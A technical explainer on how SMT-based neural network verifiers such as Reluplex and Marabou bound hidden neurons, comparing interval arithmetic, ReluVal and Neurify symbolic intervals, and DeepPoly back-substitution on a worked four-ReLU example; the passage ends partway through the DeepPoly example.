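# Symbolic intervals and DeepPoly back-substitution inside SMT-based neural network verifiers

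## Why a solver that splits on ReLUs needs bounds on hidden neurons

Neural network verification, a branch of formal methods, proves statements about all the outputs a trained network can produce on a given set of inputs. Testing checks one input at a time and leaves infinitely many unchecked between any two. This matters most where a wrong output can kill people. An early case was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose engineers explored replacing a lookup table of over 2 GB with 45 small networks. Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) judged such testing insufficient for networks and built a solver instead.

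Reluplex is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a program that decides whether a set of constraints has a solution by combining a search over either-or choices with a specialised procedure for arithmetic. Its successor, Marabou, works in a similar way, but also computes upper and lower bounds on the neurons inside the network each time the search reaches a new state (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024, *Marabou 2.0*). Its methods for computing these bounds come from other tools. Symbolic intervals come from ReluVal and its successor, Neurify. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) designed ReluVal, described in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, to avoid SMT solvers altogether. Back-substitution comes from an analysis called DeepPoly.

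### A small network and a query

Each neuron in a feedforward network takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns max(0, a) for an input a. The value before the ReLU is the neuron's pre-activation, and the value after it is the post-activation. A ReLU has two linear pieces, called phases. In the active phase, the pre-activation is zero or more and the output equals the input. In the inactive phase, the pre-activation is zero or less and the output is zero.

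The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each ranging over [−1, 1], and four ReLUs in two layers. All biases are zero.

- a1 = x1 + x2 and a2 = x1 − x2
- b1 = ReLU(a1) and b2 = ReLU(a2)
- a3 = b1 + b2 and a4 = b1 − b2
- b3 = ReLU(a3) and b4 = ReLU(a4)
- y = b3 + b4

The network's largest output is 4. Since b1 and b2 are never negative, b3 is b1 + b2, so y equals 2·b1 when b1 is the larger of the two and b1 + b2 otherwise. Neither expression can exceed 4, because b1 and b2 are at most 2. The input (1, 1) gives an output of 4.

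To prove that y always stays below 4.2, a verifier searches for an input that violates this property. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić et al., 2022) defines a verification query as the network's constraints together with the condition on the inputs and the negation of the property. Here the input condition is the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], and the negated property is y ≥ 4.2. If some input satisfies all of these constraints, the query is satisfiable (SAT), and the input is a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network on it. If no input does, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property holds. For this network the correct answer is UNSAT, with a margin of 0.2.

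### Linear solving and case splits

The weighted sums are linear equations, and the box and the output condition are linear inequalities. A linear programming solver can either find values for all the variables that satisfy these constraints or prove that none exist. It cannot handle the ReLUs, which are the only nonlinear constraints.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic loop. The verifier first gives the linear solver only the linear part of the query. If that part has no solution, the whole query is UNSAT. If the solver returns an assignment, the verifier checks whether each post-activation b is the ReLU of its pre-activation a. If all of them are, the answer is SAT. Otherwise, the verifier picks one ReLU and splits the query into two branches. One branch assumes the active phase, with a ≥ 0 and b = a, and the other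 assumes the inactive phase, with a ≤ 0 and b = 0. Both assumptions are linear, so the linear solver can use them, and the loop starts again in each branch.

Repeated splitting produces a tree. Each node is a search state, which consists of the original query plus the phases assumed so far. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) defines a subproblem the same way. The query is UNSAT only if every branch ends in a contradiction. With n ReLUs of unknown phase, there are up to 2^n phase combinations. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there can be up to about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

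This growth is probably unavoidable in general. Katz and colleagues stated that the verification problem is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their argument also shows that the difficulty lies in guessing which linear piece each ReLU uses. Once the pieces are fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The entire problem is also polynomial for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs. A verifier therefore has one fewer guess to make for each ReLU whose piece it can determine by a faster method.

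An early experiment shows how much case splitting can slow a solver. Katz and colleagues gave the commercial solver Gurobi eight simple queries on ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours each. It answered three in about a second and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, the three it answered were the ones it could solve without case splitting.

### Bounds from interval arithmetic

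Interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers, bounds hidden neurons with the least computation. For the upper bound of a weighted sum, it uses the upper bound of each variable with a positive weight and the lower bound of each variable with a negative weight. For the lower bound, it does the reverse. A ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. One pass through the layers gives every neuron concrete (numeric) lower and upper bounds. These bounds are sound, meaning that no allowed input gives a neuron a value outside its interval.

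| Value | Interval arithmetic | True range |
|---|---|---|
| a1, a2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| b1, b2 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| a3, b3 | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| a4 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| b4 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| y | [0, 6] | [0, 4] |

The bound y ≤ 6 is correct but does not rule out 4.2, so it cannot settle the query. Isac (2026), in *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, notes that bound propagation over-approximates and is therefore incomplete, meaning that on its own it can fail to prove a true property. A solver can still use these loose bounds in several other ways.

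### What the solver does with them

Bounds can fix a neuron's phase without a split. A neuron whose pre-activation bounds lie on both sides of zero is unstable, and only unstable neurons need splitting. In the small network, a3 cannot fall below zero, so its ReLU is always active and the solver can replace it with the equation b3 = a3. This leaves three unstable neurons instead of four, which reduces the number of phase combinations from sixteen to eight.

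Reluplex also derives bounds backward, from the output condition into the network. The query requires y ≥ 4.2, and b3 is at most 4. Since y = b3 + b4, any solution needs b4 ≥ 0.2. A ReLU with a positive output is active, so this fixes the phase of the fourth ReLU, again without a split. Forward interval arithmetic could not have found this, because a4 takes both signs over the input region and is guaranteed to be positive only for inputs that violate the property.

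In practice, the solver relies heavily on such deductions. Katz and colleagues often observed that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds had eliminated all the rest. For one ACAS Xu property, their solver completed proofs on 41 networks with about 1.5 million splits in total, or some 37,000 per network, which is far fewer than 2^300. The runs still took more than four days of computing altogether. More recent work seeks phase deductions directly. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, try both phases of each unstable ReLU, tighten the bounds under each assumption, and record which other phases become forced or impossible. With this and related techniques added, Marabou and another leading verifier proved up to 34% more instances unsatisfiable.

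For the neurons that stay unstable, bounds determine how much the linear solver knows about the ReLU. Without further constraints it could choose b almost independently of a. A relaxation narrows the choice: it is a set of linear inequalities that contains every point of the ReLU's graph within the given input bounds. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, introduced the one that solvers of this type commonly use. For a pre-activation a with bounds l < 0 < u, it consists of three inequalities:

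- b ≥ 0
- b ≥ a
- b ≤ u(a − l) / (u − l)

Together they enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), hence the name triangle relaxation. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues point out in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) that the triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph, so no convex relaxation that uses only a and b can be tighter. (They build tighter ones by also using the values that feed into a.) The only way to shrink the triangle is to tighten l and u.

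The triangle is tallest at a = 0, where the ReLU returns 0 but the upper line reaches −lu / (u − l). For a4, with bounds −2 and 2, the upper line is b4 ≤ a4/2 + 1, so the error at zero can be as large as 1. Bounds of −1 and 1 would halve that error and cut the triangle's area to a quarter.

These errors produce false counterexamples. Take x1 = x2 = 1, where the real network computes b2 = 0 and y = 4. The relaxation also permits b2 = 0.4, which makes b3 = 2.4 and a4 = 1.6. It then permits b4 = 1.8, so y = 2.4 + 1.8 = 4.2. A linear solver that has only the forward intervals may return this assignment, and the verifier would then have to split because two ReLUs do not hold. The derived bound b4 ≥ 0.2 rules the assignment out, because it means the fourth ReLU is active and must output 1.6, not 1.8.

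Finally, bounds can close a branch before the linear solver runs. If a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the search state has no solution. For instance, if the fourth ReLU is inactive, then b4 = 0 and y is at most 4, which contradicts y ≥ 4.2. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives an example with a longer chain of deductions. Its network computes y = −ReLU(2·x1) + ReLU(x1 − x2) for x1 in [−1, 1] and x2 in [0, 1], and the query requires y ≤ −0.5. If the first ReLU is inactive, then x1 ≤ 0. Since x2 is never negative, x1 − x2 cannot be positive, so the second ReLU is also inactive and y is 0, which contradicts the query. If the solver split on the second ReLU first, the inactive branch would give only x1 ≤ x2, which by itself does not settle the phase of the first.

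Early contradictions can also let a solver undo several splits at once. Katz and colleagues give the example of a solver that is eight splits deep when it meets a contradiction that follows from the fifth split. It can then undo splits eight, seven and six without exploring their other branches.

For these reasons, verifiers usually compute bounds before calling the linear solver. In the search procedure of Wu et al. (2022), the verifier tightens bounds at each search state, then solves the relaxed problem, and branches only if neither step gives an answer. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, likewise describe tightening bounds after each split as the way to limit the growth of the search tree.

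### The dependency problem

How much these bounds help depends on how tight they are, and interval arithmetic can make them loose. It treats neurons as if they could vary independently, even when they depend on the same input, a well-known weakness called the dependency problem. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a network that computes 2x in one neuron and −x in another and then adds the two. For x in [0, 1], the sum is x, so its true range is [0, 1], but interval arithmetic adds [0, 2] and [−1, 0] to get [−1, 2].

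The same thing happens in the small network at a3. The value b1 reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1), and b2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1). Interval arithmetic adds the two maxima and gets an upper bound of 4 for a3, but its true maximum is 2. As the table shows, a3 is the only hidden neuron whose interval is too wide, and it accounts for the entire error in y. With the bound b3 ≤ 2, plain interval arithmetic would have given y ≤ 2 + 2 = 4, and the verifier would have returned UNSAT without splitting or using a linear solver.

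Such errors compound in deeper networks, because a wide interval in one layer enters every sum in the next. In *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced Neurify, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) object to Ehlers's method mainly because the triangle is only as good as l and u, which he estimated with naive intervals. This criticism is slightly unfair, because Ehlers used intervals only as a starting point. He then tightened them by using the linear solver to minimise and maximise each neuron's value, a step he could repeat as the bounds improved. However, this requires two linear programs per neuron, or about 600 for the ReLUs alone in an ACAS Xu network, and a verifier that recomputed the bounds at each search state would have to solve them thousands of times.

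The example of 2x − x suggests a method that needs less computation. If the verifier stores the two neurons as the expressions 2x and −x and substitutes the bounds on x only at the end, the sum simplifies to x and its range is [0, 1].

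## Symbolic intervals in ReluVal and Neurify

ReluVal applies this idea to whole networks. For each neuron it stores two linear expressions in the network's inputs, Eq_low and Eq_up, and the neuron's value lies between them for every allowed input. Wang and colleagues call the method symbolic interval propagation because it carries these pairs forward from the input layer to the output. Neurify works the same way but loses less information at unstable ReLUs.

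### From one layer to the next

In the first layer, both expressions are simply the weighted sum itself. For a1 in the small network, Eq_low = Eq_up = x1 + x2. In later layers the program combines the pairs of the previous layer, and the sign of each weight determines which expression it uses. Let W+ be the layer's weight matrix with zeros in place of its negative entries, W− the same matrix with zeros in place of its positive entries, and c the vector of biases. The update is then:

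- Eq_up = W+ · Eq_up(previous) + W− · Eq_low(previous) + c
- Eq_low = W+ · Eq_low(previous) + W− · Eq_up(previous) + c

For example, the upper expression for a4 = b1 − b2 is the upper expression of b1 minus the lower expression of b2. This applies the rule of interval arithmetic to expressions instead of numbers, so terms in the same input can cancel.

The program still needs numeric bounds to decide whether a ReLU is stable. It computes them by concretization, which replaces each input with its upper or lower bound according to the sign of its coefficient. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) give a formula for this in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. The largest value of a linear expression over a box is its value at the centre plus the sum, over all inputs, of the coefficient's absolute value times half the width of the input's range. The smallest value is the value at the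 centre minus the same sum.

The memory needed per neuron depends on the number of network inputs, since each of the neuron's two expressions has one coefficient per input and a constant. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so each neuron needs 12 numbers. In a network that takes 784-pixel images as input, each neuron needs 1,570.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the gain with a toy network that computes a steering angle from the distance d to an intruding aircraft and the aircraft's angle of approach t, where d is in [4, 6] and t is in [1, 5]. The steering angle must not exceed 20. One hidden neuron computes 2d + 3t, another computes d + t, and the output is their difference.

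Interval arithmetic bounds the hidden neurons by [11, 27] and [5, 11], so the output range is [11 − 11, 27 − 5] = [0, 22], which is too wide to prove the property. The output cannot reach 22, because the first neuron equals 27 only when d = 6 and t = 5, and the second equals 5 only when d = 4 and t = 1. Symbolic intervals keep each neuron's expression in terms of d and t. Both hidden neurons are always positive, so their expressions pass through the ReLUs unchanged. The output is then (2d + 3t) − (d + t) = d + 2t, which has the range [6, 16], so the property holds.

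Here the symbolic range is exact. Wang and colleagues proved in their Neurify paper that this is true of any network whose ReLUs are all stable on the given inputs, because Eq_low and Eq_up then stay identical in every layer. All of the error comes from unstable ReLUs.

### What ReluVal does at a ReLU

ReluVal distinguishes three cases by the smallest value of Eq_low and the largest value of Eq_up.

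- **Keep.** If Eq_low is never negative, the ReLU is always active, and both expressions pass through unchanged.
- **Set to zero.** If Eq_up is never positive, the ReLU is always inactive, and both expressions become 0.
- **Concretize.** Otherwise the neuron counts as unstable. Eq_low becomes 0, and Eq_up becomes a constant, namely its own largest value. ReluVal makes an exception for some upper expressions and keeps them.

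The running text of Wang and colleagues can be read as applying this exception, and so keeping Eq_up, whenever the largest value of Eq_up is positive. In their Algorithm 1, however, the test is inside the branch for unstable neurons, and an earlier line has already removed every neuron whose Eq_up has a largest value of zero or less. Testing the largest value again would be redundant, so the algorithm makes sense only if the test concerns the smallest value.

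Only the test of Eq_up's smallest value is sound. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so a ≤ Eq_up implies ReLU(a) ≤ ReLU(Eq_up). If Eq_up is never negative, ReLU(Eq_up) equals Eq_up, so the program can keep the expression. If Eq_up is negative for some input, it is no longer an upper bound there, because the ReLU's output is zero.

A small example shows why testing the largest value is unsound. Suppose a network outputs ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2) on the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. The second ReLU is always active. In the first, x1 + x2 has a maximum of 2, so a program that tests the maximum would keep x1 + x2 as the upper expression. It would then conclude that the output is at most (x1 + x2) − (x1 + x2 + 2) = −2, which is false because the input (−1, −1) gives an output of 0. In the sound version, which Liu and colleagues state both as a formula and in code, the program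 keeps the upper expression only if its minimum is at least zero.

The exception applies only in deeper layers, where Eq_low and Eq_up can differ. In the first hidden layer they are still identical, so the upper expression of an unstable neuron is negative for some inputs, and ReluVal replaces it with a constant.

With the sound test, ReluVal's bounds are never looser than those of interval arithmetic. At every input, Eq_up is at most the upper bound that interval arithmetic computes for the neuron, and Eq_low is at least the lower bound. Weighted sums and all three ReLU cases preserve this relation.

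### ReluVal on the small network

On the small network, however, ReluVal's bound is no tighter than the one from plain interval arithmetic. The pre-activations a1 = x1 + x2 and a2 = x1 − x2 both range over [−2, 2], so both ReLUs are unstable, and ReluVal replaces each neuron's lower and upper expressions with the constants 0 and 2. The expressions no longer contain the inputs, so the remaining steps are interval arithmetic and the upper bound on y stays at 6.

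The loss can be just as large for a ReLU that is barely unstable. If a pre-activation ranges over [−0.1, 2], the ReLU acts as the identity on almost the whole range, but in the first layer ReluVal still discards the expression and passes on the constants 0 and 2.

When the output range is too wide to decide the property, ReluVal compensates by halving the range of one input and repeating the analysis on both halves. In the steering example, this would have been enough even without symbolic expressions, because halving the range of t gives output ranges of [2, 16] and [6, 20], neither of which exceeds 20. ReluVal chooses which input to bisect by bounding the gradient of the output with respect to each input, multiplying this bound by the width of the input's range, and picking the input with the largest product. If the output only rises or only falls as some input increases, ReluVal checks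 just the two endpoints of that input's range. It also runs the network on the midpoint of each box, in case that is a counterexample.

On the small network, four bisections of x2 are enough to prove that y stays below 4.2. They leave five strips, with x2 in [−1, 0], [0, 0.5], [0.5, 0.75], [0.75, 0.875] and [0.875, 1]. Even interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 4 on the first four strips and y ≤ 4.125 on the last.

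Wang and colleagues proved that such refinement always converges. If the program cuts every input range into N equal parts, the excess width of the output range shrinks at least in proportion to 1/N. But a network with d inputs then needs N^d boxes. Cutting each range in half gives 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network and 2^784 for a network that reads 784 pixels. ReluVal does not cut every range, but with hundreds of inputs a single cut removes very little of the error, so such networks need tighter bounds before any splitting starts.

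### Neurify's sloped bounds

Neurify keeps an expression in the inputs even when a ReLU is unstable. Wang and colleagues call this symbolic linear relaxation. For an expression Eq whose values range from l < 0 to u > 0, it uses two lines with the same slope, u/(u − l):

- as a lower bound on ReLU(Eq): u/(u − l) · Eq
- as an upper bound on ReLU(Eq): u/(u − l) · (Eq − l)

The upper line is the upper edge of the triangle relaxation. The lower line runs parallel to it through the origin.

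Both lines have the same maximum error, −lu/(u − l). The upper line reaches it at zero. The lower line is exact at zero and reaches the maximum error at both l and u. For l = −2 and u = 2, this error is 1, whereas ReluVal's constant upper bound of 2 is off by 2 wherever the ReLU is inactive. For the barely unstable ReLU with the range [−0.1, 2], the maximum error is 0.2/2.1, or about 0.095.

No other straight line has a smaller maximum error. Suppose an upper line has slope k and height m at zero. It stays above the graph at u only if ku + m ≥ u, and at l only if kl + m ≥ 0. Together these require 1 − m/u ≤ k ≤ m/(−l), which is possible only if m ≥ −lu/(u − l). A lower line with slope k must pass through or below the origin, so its error is at least −kl at l and at least u(1 − k) at u. The larger of these two bounds is smallest when they are equal, at k = u/(u − l).

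The slope also preserves dependencies that a constant loses. The two parallel lines represent the ReLU's output as u/(u − l) · Eq + e, where e is an unknown error between 0 and −lu/(u − l). Later layers treat the errors of different neurons as independent, but the Eq term still refers to the inputs and can cancel. Suppose two neurons have the same pre-activation a in [−2, 2], and the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The true difference is always 0. ReluVal subtracts [0, 2] from [0, 2] and gets [−2, 2]. Neurify bounds both outputs between a/2 and a/2 + 1, so the a/2 terms cancel and only the errors contribute to the range, which is [−1, 1].

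In deeper layers, where Eq_low and Eq_up differ, Neurify treats each expression separately, according to its own range. The appendix of Wang and colleagues lists four combinations but prints the same condition for two of them. Liu and colleagues give a rule that avoids this problem. If an expression is never negative, it stays as it is. If it is never positive, it becomes 0. If it takes both signs, the sloped line replaces it, with l and u computed from that expression alone. The lower and upper lines may then have different slopes, so the two bounds are parallel only where Eq_low and Eq_up were still identical.

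### Neurify on the small network

For b1 and b2, the slope is 2/(2 + 2) = 1/2. Neurify computes the following expressions:

- b1 lies between (x1 + x2)/2 and (x1 + x2)/2 + 1
- b2 lies between (x1 − x2)/2 and (x1 − x2)/2 + 1
- a3 = b1 + b2 lies between x1 and x1 + 2, so its range is [−1, 3]
- a4 = b1 − b2 lies between x2 − 1 and x2 + 1, so its range is [−2, 2]

One of the inputs cancels in each sum. At the second layer of ReLUs, the upper expressions x1 + 2 and x2 + 1 are never negative, so Neurify keeps them. For the lower expressions, it replaces x1, which can be negative or positive, with x1/2, and x2 − 1, which is never positive, with 0. The output y therefore lies between x1/2 and x1 + x2 + 3, which gives the range [−0.5, 5].

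The separate treatment helps at a4. A single slope for the combined range [−2, 2] would give the upper expression x2/2 + 1.5 for b4. The expression x2 + 1 is lower everywhere except at x2 = 1, where the two are equal.

The upper bound on y has fallen from 6 to 5, which is still too high to rule out 4.2. The lower bound on a3 has become worse, dropping from 0 with interval arithmetic to −1 with Neurify. Neurify's lower line for each of the two ReLUs falls below zero on the inactive side, so the method no longer uses the fact that a ReLU's output is never negative. Liu and colleagues note that Neurify's range for a neuron is not always contained in ReluVal's.

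A negative weight in the next layer also turns such a loose lower bound into a loose upper bound. For a neuron that computes −b1, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0, while Neurify gives −(x1 + x2)/2, which can be as large as 1.

A verifier should therefore compute both sets of bounds and intersect them. If both intervals are sound, the neuron's value lies in each, so their intersection is also sound.

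| Value | Interval arithmetic and ReluVal | Neurify | Intersection | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1, b2 | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| a3 | [0, 4] | [−1, 3] | [0, 3] | [0, 2] |
| a4 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| b3 | [0, 4] | [−0.5, 3] | [0, 3] | [0, 2] |
| b4 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| y | [0, 6] | [−0.5, 5] | [0, 5] | [0, 4] |

The intersection at a3 leaves the solver with three neurons to split on. With Neurify's range alone, the third ReLU would look unstable again, and the solver would have four. The tighter upper bound also strengthens the deduction from the output condition. Since b3 is at most 3, y ≥ 4.2 now requires b4 ≥ 1.2, whereas interval arithmetic gave only b4 ≥ 0.2.

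The example also qualifies Wang and colleagues' claim that their relaxation is the tightest achievable. It has the smallest maximum error at a single ReLU, but this does not guarantee the tightest bounds in later layers, because the best lower line depends on how those layers use the neuron. In *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues work through a network with the same hidden layers, using the constant 0 as the lower bound for unstable ReLUs. They obtain [0, 3] for a3 directly, and their upper bound on y is also 5. In the example of two neurons with the same pre-activation, however, the constant would do worse, because the lower expression of one neuron would no longer cancel against the upper expression of the other. The range of the difference would return to [−2, 2].

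### What the first experiments measured

In the introduction to the ReluVal paper, Wang and colleagues write that symbolic intervals reduce the error in the output bounds by 85.67% compared with interval arithmetic. In the Neurify paper, they write that symbolic linear relaxation cuts on average 59.64% more error than ReluVal's method. Both figures are hard to interpret because they are given without the networks, input ranges or number of runs used to compute them.

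In the Neurify paper, Wang and colleagues also measured the average width of the output ranges for three networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset of small greyscale images. They used 100 random images and allowed every pixel to change by up to 1, 5, 10, 15 or 25.

| Hidden layers | Interval arithmetic | Neurify | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 24 neurons | 111.87 | 52.22 | 53% |
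| 2 × 50 neurons | 230.27 | 101.72 | 56% |
| 2 × 512 neurons | 1,271.19 | 624.27 | 51% |

Wang and colleagues report these results as improvements of 104% to 126% because they divide the difference by the smaller width. In other words, Neurify roughly halved the width. The comparison is with interval arithmetic, so it does not show how much Neurify gained over ReluVal. If both headline figures applied to the same networks, Neurify would leave only about 6% of interval arithmetic's error. This does not contradict the halved width, because the widths include the true output range as well as the error, but converting between the two results requires knowing the true range.

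Both papers also report running times on ACAS Xu for ten properties from the Reluplex paper and five new ones. The times below, in seconds, are for five of these fifteen properties and show the range. A ">" means that Reluplex reached a time limit.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | > 443,561 | 14,603 | 459 |
| 2 | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 16,492 |
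| 6 | 1 | 220,331 | 47 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 1 | > 86,400 | 9,240 | 564 |
| 12 | 1 | 2,556 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal is 200 times faster than Reluplex on average. The speedup ranges from about 1 for property 2 to more than 24,000 for property 12, so the average is a poor guide to any one query. Neurify was 1.2 to 45 times faster than ReluVal on every property except property 12. The Neurify paper repeats the Reluplex and ReluVal times from the earlier ReluVal paper.

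These times do not isolate the effect of the bounds. ReluVal distributes its boxes over many processor threads, which Wang and colleagues present as an advantage over SMT solvers, so part of the speed-up may come from the hardware. The three tools also split differently, with Reluplex splitting on ReLUs, ReluVal bisecting inputs, and Neurify splitting on neurons using a linear solver. ACAS Xu suits bisection unusually well because it has only five inputs.

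Two other experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the bounds, because they change the bounds and keep the search the same. In the ReluVal paper, Wang and colleagues compared bisection with symbolic intervals against bisection with interval arithmetic. Symbolic intervals reduced the average depth of the bisection tree by up to 49% and the running time by 99.99%. A modest reduction in depth can save this much time because each additional level can double the number of boxes. In the Neurify paper, they added the sloped relaxation to ReluVal and left its bisection unchanged. On 100 random MNIST images, with a limit of 600 seconds each, this version settled 15% more cases on average, a far smaller gain than the differences in running time on ACAS Xu would suggest.

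Tight bounds made the search much shorter, but without splitting they were often too loose to decide larger input regions. On an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, symbolic linear relaxation without splitting on neurons left 2 of 100 images undecided when each pixel could change by up to 2. It left 58 undecided at a change of 5, and all 100 at a change of 10. With splitting, Neurify reduced the 58 to 12, but it still left 90 images undecided at a change of 10.

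### From rival tools to parts of a solver

Wang and colleagues presented ReluVal and Neurify as alternatives to SMT solvers, but an SMT solver can also use the tools' bounds, because computing them requires only the network's weights and a range for each input.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, made this connection early. They extended ReluVal's symbolic propagation to other ways of representing sets of values, passed the resulting bounds on hidden neurons to Reluplex, and found that this improved its performance. For the output of an unstable ReLU, they introduce a new variable, bounded below by 0 and above by the best known upper bound, rather than using a constant or a sloped line as ReluVal and Neurify do. Later expressions can refer to this variable, so contributions of the same hidden neuron can still cancel, although the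 variable's connection to the inputs is lost. With plain intervals, this again gives y ≤ 6 on the small network, because the new variables for b1 and b2 can both be 2 at once.

Kouvaros and colleagues observe that SMT-based methods frequently use symbolic interval propagation to compute bounds for their ReLU encodings or for other preprocessing. They cite Marabou, which has its own version of these bounds, as an example.

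## Back-substitution in DeepPoly

Neurify expresses each neuron's bounds in terms of the network's inputs as soon as it reaches the neuron. DeepPoly expresses them in terms of the previous layer and substitutes back to the inputs only to compute a numeric bound. On the small network, DeepPoly's approach lowers the upper bound on y from 5 to 4.5.

In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) built DeepPoly as an abstract interpreter, a program analysis tool that runs a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on single values. The abstract domain fixes which descriptions the tool may use, and each operation in the program needs a rule for updating them. A ReLU network has only two operations, the weighted sum and the ReLU.

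### What DeepPoly stores

DeepPoly treats a neuron's pre-activation and post-activation as two separate variables. For each variable v it stores four items:

- a lower expression L and an upper expression U, both linear in earlier variables, with L ≤ v ≤ U
- a concrete lower bound l and a concrete upper bound u, with l ≤ v ≤ u

The definition allows L and U to refer to any earlier variable, but in a plain layered network they refer only to the previous layer. For a pre-activation, both expressions are the weighted sum, so this step adds no error.

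For the post-activation b of a ReLU whose pre-activation a lies in [l, u], there are three cases:

- **Always inactive (u ≤ 0).** Both expressions and both concrete bounds are 0.
- **Always active (l ≥ 0).** Both expressions are a, and b takes over the concrete bounds of a.
- **Unstable (l < 0 < u).** The upper expression is u(a − l)/(u − l). The lower expression is λa, where λ is either 0 or 1. The concrete bounds are λl and u.

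The upper line is the upper edge of the triangle relaxation. The triangle also has two lower lines, b ≥ 0 and b ≥ a, but DeepPoly keeps only one of them because keeping both would make the number of lower expressions grow exponentially. If b1 and b2 each had two lower lines, their sum a3 would have the four lower expressions 0, a1, a2 and a1 + a2, and a sum with p positive coefficients would have 2^p.

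DeepPoly chooses the lower line that leaves the smaller area between it and the upper line. This area is u(u − l)/2 with slope 0 and −l(u − l)/2 with slope 1. The lower bound is therefore 0 if u ≤ −l, which means the ReLU is inactive on at least half of its input range, and a otherwise.

For a barely unstable ReLU with the input range [−0.1, 2], DeepPoly picks a lower bound with slope 1, and its relaxation has an area of 0.105. Neurify's parallel lines enclose an area of 0.2, and the full triangle has an area of 0.1. DeepPoly's maximum error is slightly larger than Neurify's (0.1 versus 0.095).

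### The algorithm

The ReLU rule needs concrete bounds on the pre-activation. DeepPoly computes them by back-substitution, which works as follows for an upper bound:

1. Start with the neuron's weighted sum of post-activations.
2. Replace each post-activation that has a positive coefficient with its upper expression, and each one that has a negative coefficient with its lower expression.
3. Replace each pre-activation with its own weighted sum, multiply out, and add up the coefficients of each variable.
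4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain.
5. Concretize the result over the input box.

For a lower bound, the upper and lower expressions trade places in step 2, and step 5 takes the minimum instead of the maximum.

As a formula, if the current upper bound is c + Σ wj·vj, the next one is

c + Σ ( max(0, wj)·Uj + min(wj, 0)·Lj ).

Singh and colleagues store the range of each input as a pair of constant expressions, so concretization is the last substitution in their version. The input region can also be an ℓp ball instead of a box. For a ball of radius ε around a point x0, the maximum of w·x + c is w·x0 + ε‖w‖q + c, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) derives this closed form from Hölder's inequality.

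DeepPoly goes through the network from front to back. At each hidden layer, it runs two back-substitutions per neuron, one for the concrete lower bound and one for the concrete upper bound. It then uses these bounds to choose the lines for the layer's ReLUs.

### Why the bounds are sound

The claim is that, for every allowed input, the values the network computes satisfy every inequality DeepPoly has stored. The proof goes through the variables in order.

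A pre-activation equals its weighted sum, so its expressions are correct. A stable ReLU equals 0 or a, so its expressions are correct too. For an unstable ReLU, the lines must satisfy λa ≤ max(0, a) ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l) whenever l ≤ a ≤ u:

- If a < 0, then λa ≤ 0, and the upper line is at least 0 because a ≥ l.
- If a ≥ 0, then λa ≤ a. The upper line is at least a exactly when a(u − l) ≤ u(a − l), which simplifies to a ≤ u.

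To check the substitution step, suppose that c + Σ wj·vj is a valid upper bound. If wj is positive, vj ≤ Uj gives wj·vj ≤ wj·Uj. If wj is negative, vj ≥ Lj gives wj·vj ≤ wj·Lj. Adding these inequalities shows that the new expression is at least as large as the old one, so it is also a valid upper bound. The same argument applies to every later step, including concretization.

The proof holds for any slope λ between 0 and 1, so the choice of λ affects only how tight the bounds are. It also shows that a program may stop back-substitution at any layer and insert that layer's concrete bounds. But the proof is for exact arithmetic, so on a computer DeepPoly has to round each operation in the direction that keeps the bounds sound.

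### DeepPoly on the small network

Both a1 and a2 range over [−2, 2]. The two areas are equal, so DeepPoly uses slope 0, and each of b1 and b2 lies between 0 and a/2 + 1, where a is its own pre-activation. Back-substitution then gives the bounds of the second layer:

- a3 = b1 + b2 ≤ a1/2 + a2/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3
- a3 ≥ 0 + 0 = 0
- a4 = b1 − b2 ≤ (a1/2 + 1) − 0 = x1/2 + x2/2 + 1 ≤ 2
- a4 ≥ 0 − (a2/2 + 1) = −x1/2 + x2/2 − 1 ≥ −2

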